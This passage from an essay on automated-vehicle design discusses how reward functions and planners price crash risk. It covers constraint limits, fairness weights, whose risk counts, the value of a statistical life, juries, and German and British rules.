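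Choosing the limit is difficult in practice. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) compared return with cost on eight safety tasks and found the results highly sensitive to both the multiplier and the limit. Some systems learn a different multiplier for each situation. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a driving planner's multiplier is zero when the car is safe, finite at the edge of safety and infinite when no safe option exists. The planner treats any multiplier above a threshold as infinite, and its designers still had to choose that threshold.

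### Leaving the weights open

Training with several separate objectives postpones the decision about how much distance to trade for a crash. Knox and colleagues point out that someone often still has to choose the weights after training, before the software can do its task. For example, the truck with separate costs for electricity and the driver's time needed three weights before it could drive.

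Postponing the choice lets an operator see how the car drives under each set of weights before picking one. But the operator may also pass the choice on to passengers.

Surmann and colleagues tested each level of their style weights in 20 episodes. More weight on speed raised the car's average speed, and more weight on aggressiveness raised its average acceleration. A faster style can be more dangerous even though users can't change the collision penalty. If crashes per kilometre rise with the square of speed, a passenger who chooses a 10 per cent faster style causes 21 per cent more crashes over the same distance, and some of the victims will be outside the car.

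### Who gains and who bears the risk

Passengers save time when a car drives faster, but they share the extra danger with everyone around them. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a survey finding that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them regardless of the harm to others, which gives manufacturers a reason to build such cars.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, tested how much it matters whose risk a planner counts. They estimate expected severity separately for each party, because the same situation can be more dangerous for one than for the other. For example, a cyclist suffers more in a collision than the people in the car, and a driver may not see a car overtaking in the blind spot. The planner minimised the car's own risk, other road users' risk or the average of the two, while trying to keep to its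 intended path and speed.

Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios at junctions, merges and on a highway. Counting everyone's risk, rather than only the car's, raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The result depended on how well other road users could predict the car's movements. The average distance travelled changed by less than 2 per cent in every type of scenario, so passengers lost little time. Counting only other road users' risk produced the highest total risk. It put the car in much more danger without making everyone else consistently safer.

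These figures come from the planner's estimates of risk, not from injuries. The other vehicles followed fixed paths whatever the car did, and the researchers chose how uncertain each road user was about the car.

Averaging the two kinds of risk gives a unit of expected harm the same weight whoever suffers it. A single crash price does the same if it covers everyone, so the experiment supports counting people outside the car at the same price as passengers. It doesn't show whether the remaining risk is fairly shared.

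Geisslinger and colleagues build fairness into the planner itself. Their planner sets a maximum acceptable risk for each manoeuvre, and chooses among the options below it by weighing risk against travel time and comfort. If every option exceeds the maximum, only risk counts. The risk term combines four things:

- the average risk to everyone
- the differences in risk between people
- the greatest possible harm to anyone, however unlikely
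- a reduction for the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, such as a pedestrian who breaks the rules by running into the road

They compared this fair planner with a selfish one, which counted only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk, in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They left out the reduction for responsibility because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the car's own risk was similar under the fair and selfish planners, but other road users, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced less risk under the fair one. In the simulated accidents, total harm to other road users was similar under these two planners, but there were too few accidents to conclude much.

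Fairness terms also need weights. Geisslinger and colleagues gave every principle equal weight in their tests, which can favour an option that makes one person worse off and nobody better off. Suppose two people face risks of 0.02 and 0.04. The average risk is 0.03 and the difference is 0.02, for a total of 0.05. If the car raises the first person's risk to 0.04, the average rises to 0.04 but the difference falls to zero, so the total drops to 0.04. If the greatest possible harm is the same in both cases, the planner chooses the second option. To prevent this with two people, the weight on the difference must be less than half the weight on the average.

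Compensation is another way to make an unequal risk fairer, and Goodall includes it among the questions a designer should ask. A crash penalty in the reward makes the car drive more carefully, but it does not compensate the people who are still at risk.

### One value for every life

The value of a statistical life comes from small risks spread over many people. Goodall warns against applying it when a death is fairly certain, because most people would not use it to decide whether to rescue trapped miners. He suggests making the value of a life rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

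A penalty that applies only after a crash cannot treat a high risk to one person as worse than a tiny risk to many people when the expected deaths are equal. Suppose one manoeuvre exposes a single person to a 10 per cent risk of death, and another exposes 100,000 people to a risk of one in a million each. Both cause 0.1 expected deaths, so at $14.2 million per death both reduce the expected return by $1.42 million. To treat the first as worse, the designer would have to penalise the estimated risk before the outcome is known. Most manoeuvres involve risks small enough for the ordinary calculation, so this objection applies mainly to emergencies in which one person is likely to die.

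People with higher incomes tend to pay more for safety. Economists who favour letting the value vary with income argue that it should reflect what people would choose to spend on their own safety. If added safety means higher fares or slower trips, a uniform value makes poorer passengers accept more safety than they would choose, and gives richer passengers less.

The argument for a uniform value is stronger when someone else bears the risk. If the penalty for hitting a pedestrian rose with the pedestrian's income, the reward would favour faster driving in poor neighbourhoods. When k is 2, halving the penalty raises the best speed by 26 per cent and crashes per kilometre by 59 per cent. Pedestrians in poor neighbourhoods would face more danger without agreeing to it or being compensated. A crash penalty that covers strangers should therefore value their lives equally.

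Even then, income affects the trade through the value of time. At the federal values of time for trips between cities, with k at 2 and everything else the same, the best speed is about 10 per cent higher for a business traveller than for someone on a personal trip, and the car crashes 20 per cent more often per kilometre. Giving people outside the car equal protection would also require a uniform value of time.

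A price based on severity can also be unfair. Goodall describes a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The car would hit the rider with the helmet, who is likely to suffer less but took more care. If cars keep longer gaps behind vehicles that do a lot of damage in a collision, they may crash more often with smaller, cheaper cars, whose owners may have lower incomes. A designer can leave such details out of the price, as Geisslinger and colleagues do when they ignore age, gender and quality of life in estimating harm.

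### Courts and ethics rules

Writing down a price for crashes may expose a company to larger damages. In experiments published in 2000, the economist Kip Viscusi asked mock jurors to judge companies that had decided against a safety improvement. The jurors tended to punish a company more if it had compared costs and benefits first. A company that used a higher value of life could even face a larger award, apparently because the jurors started from that figure when setting damages.

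This gives companies a reason to leave the price implicit, as it is in most published rewards. It also weakens the legal defence that Liu and colleagues proposed, because a jury may see the same calculation as evidence of callousness instead of care. Goodall is more hopeful that the public will accept a car's decisions about risk if the company explains and justifies them openly.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. They put human life above property and, in unavoidable accidents, forbid distinctions based on personal features such as age or sex. They also forbid offsetting victims against one another, but allow general programming that reduces the number of injuries. A uniform value of life satisfies the ban on personal distinctions, but adding property damage to the same total can conflict with the priority for life. At the prices given earlier,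 a 0.1 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian at 50 km/h costs about $2,240 and a certain crash that only damages property costs about $9,500, so minimising the total cost favours risking the pedestrian. Geisslinger and colleagues leave property damage out of their estimate of harm because they think personal injury must clearly take priority. Applied strictly, though, that priority would justify destroying any amount of property to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of an injury.

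British law sets a level of care without stating a price for crashes. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must set safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers still trade some safety for time, so this standard also implies a price. The average American driver, who may be less careful than the Act requires, has one police-reported crash per 800,000 km. If that rate were the limit and a car reached it at 50 km/h, the multiplier would be about $265,000 with k at 2, or $151,000 with k at 3.5. The official average cost of such a crash, $224,000, is between the two.

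### Who should choose

Goodall borrows the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. A passenger who selects a faster driving style belongs to all three groups when the risk is to the passenger. That choice also puts pedestrians at risk, though they neither make it nor save any time. Manufacturers also benefit from risks to other people if faster cars sell better.

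For this reason, a public authority should set the price or limit for harm to people outside the car. Passengers can reasonably choose settings that affect only themselves, such as how gently the car brakes when nobody is close behind. Geisslinger and colleagues also want to allow some user choice, but think the weights and the maximum acceptable risk should come from a consensus among all road users. They point out that authorities already weigh risk against traffic flow when they set speed limits.
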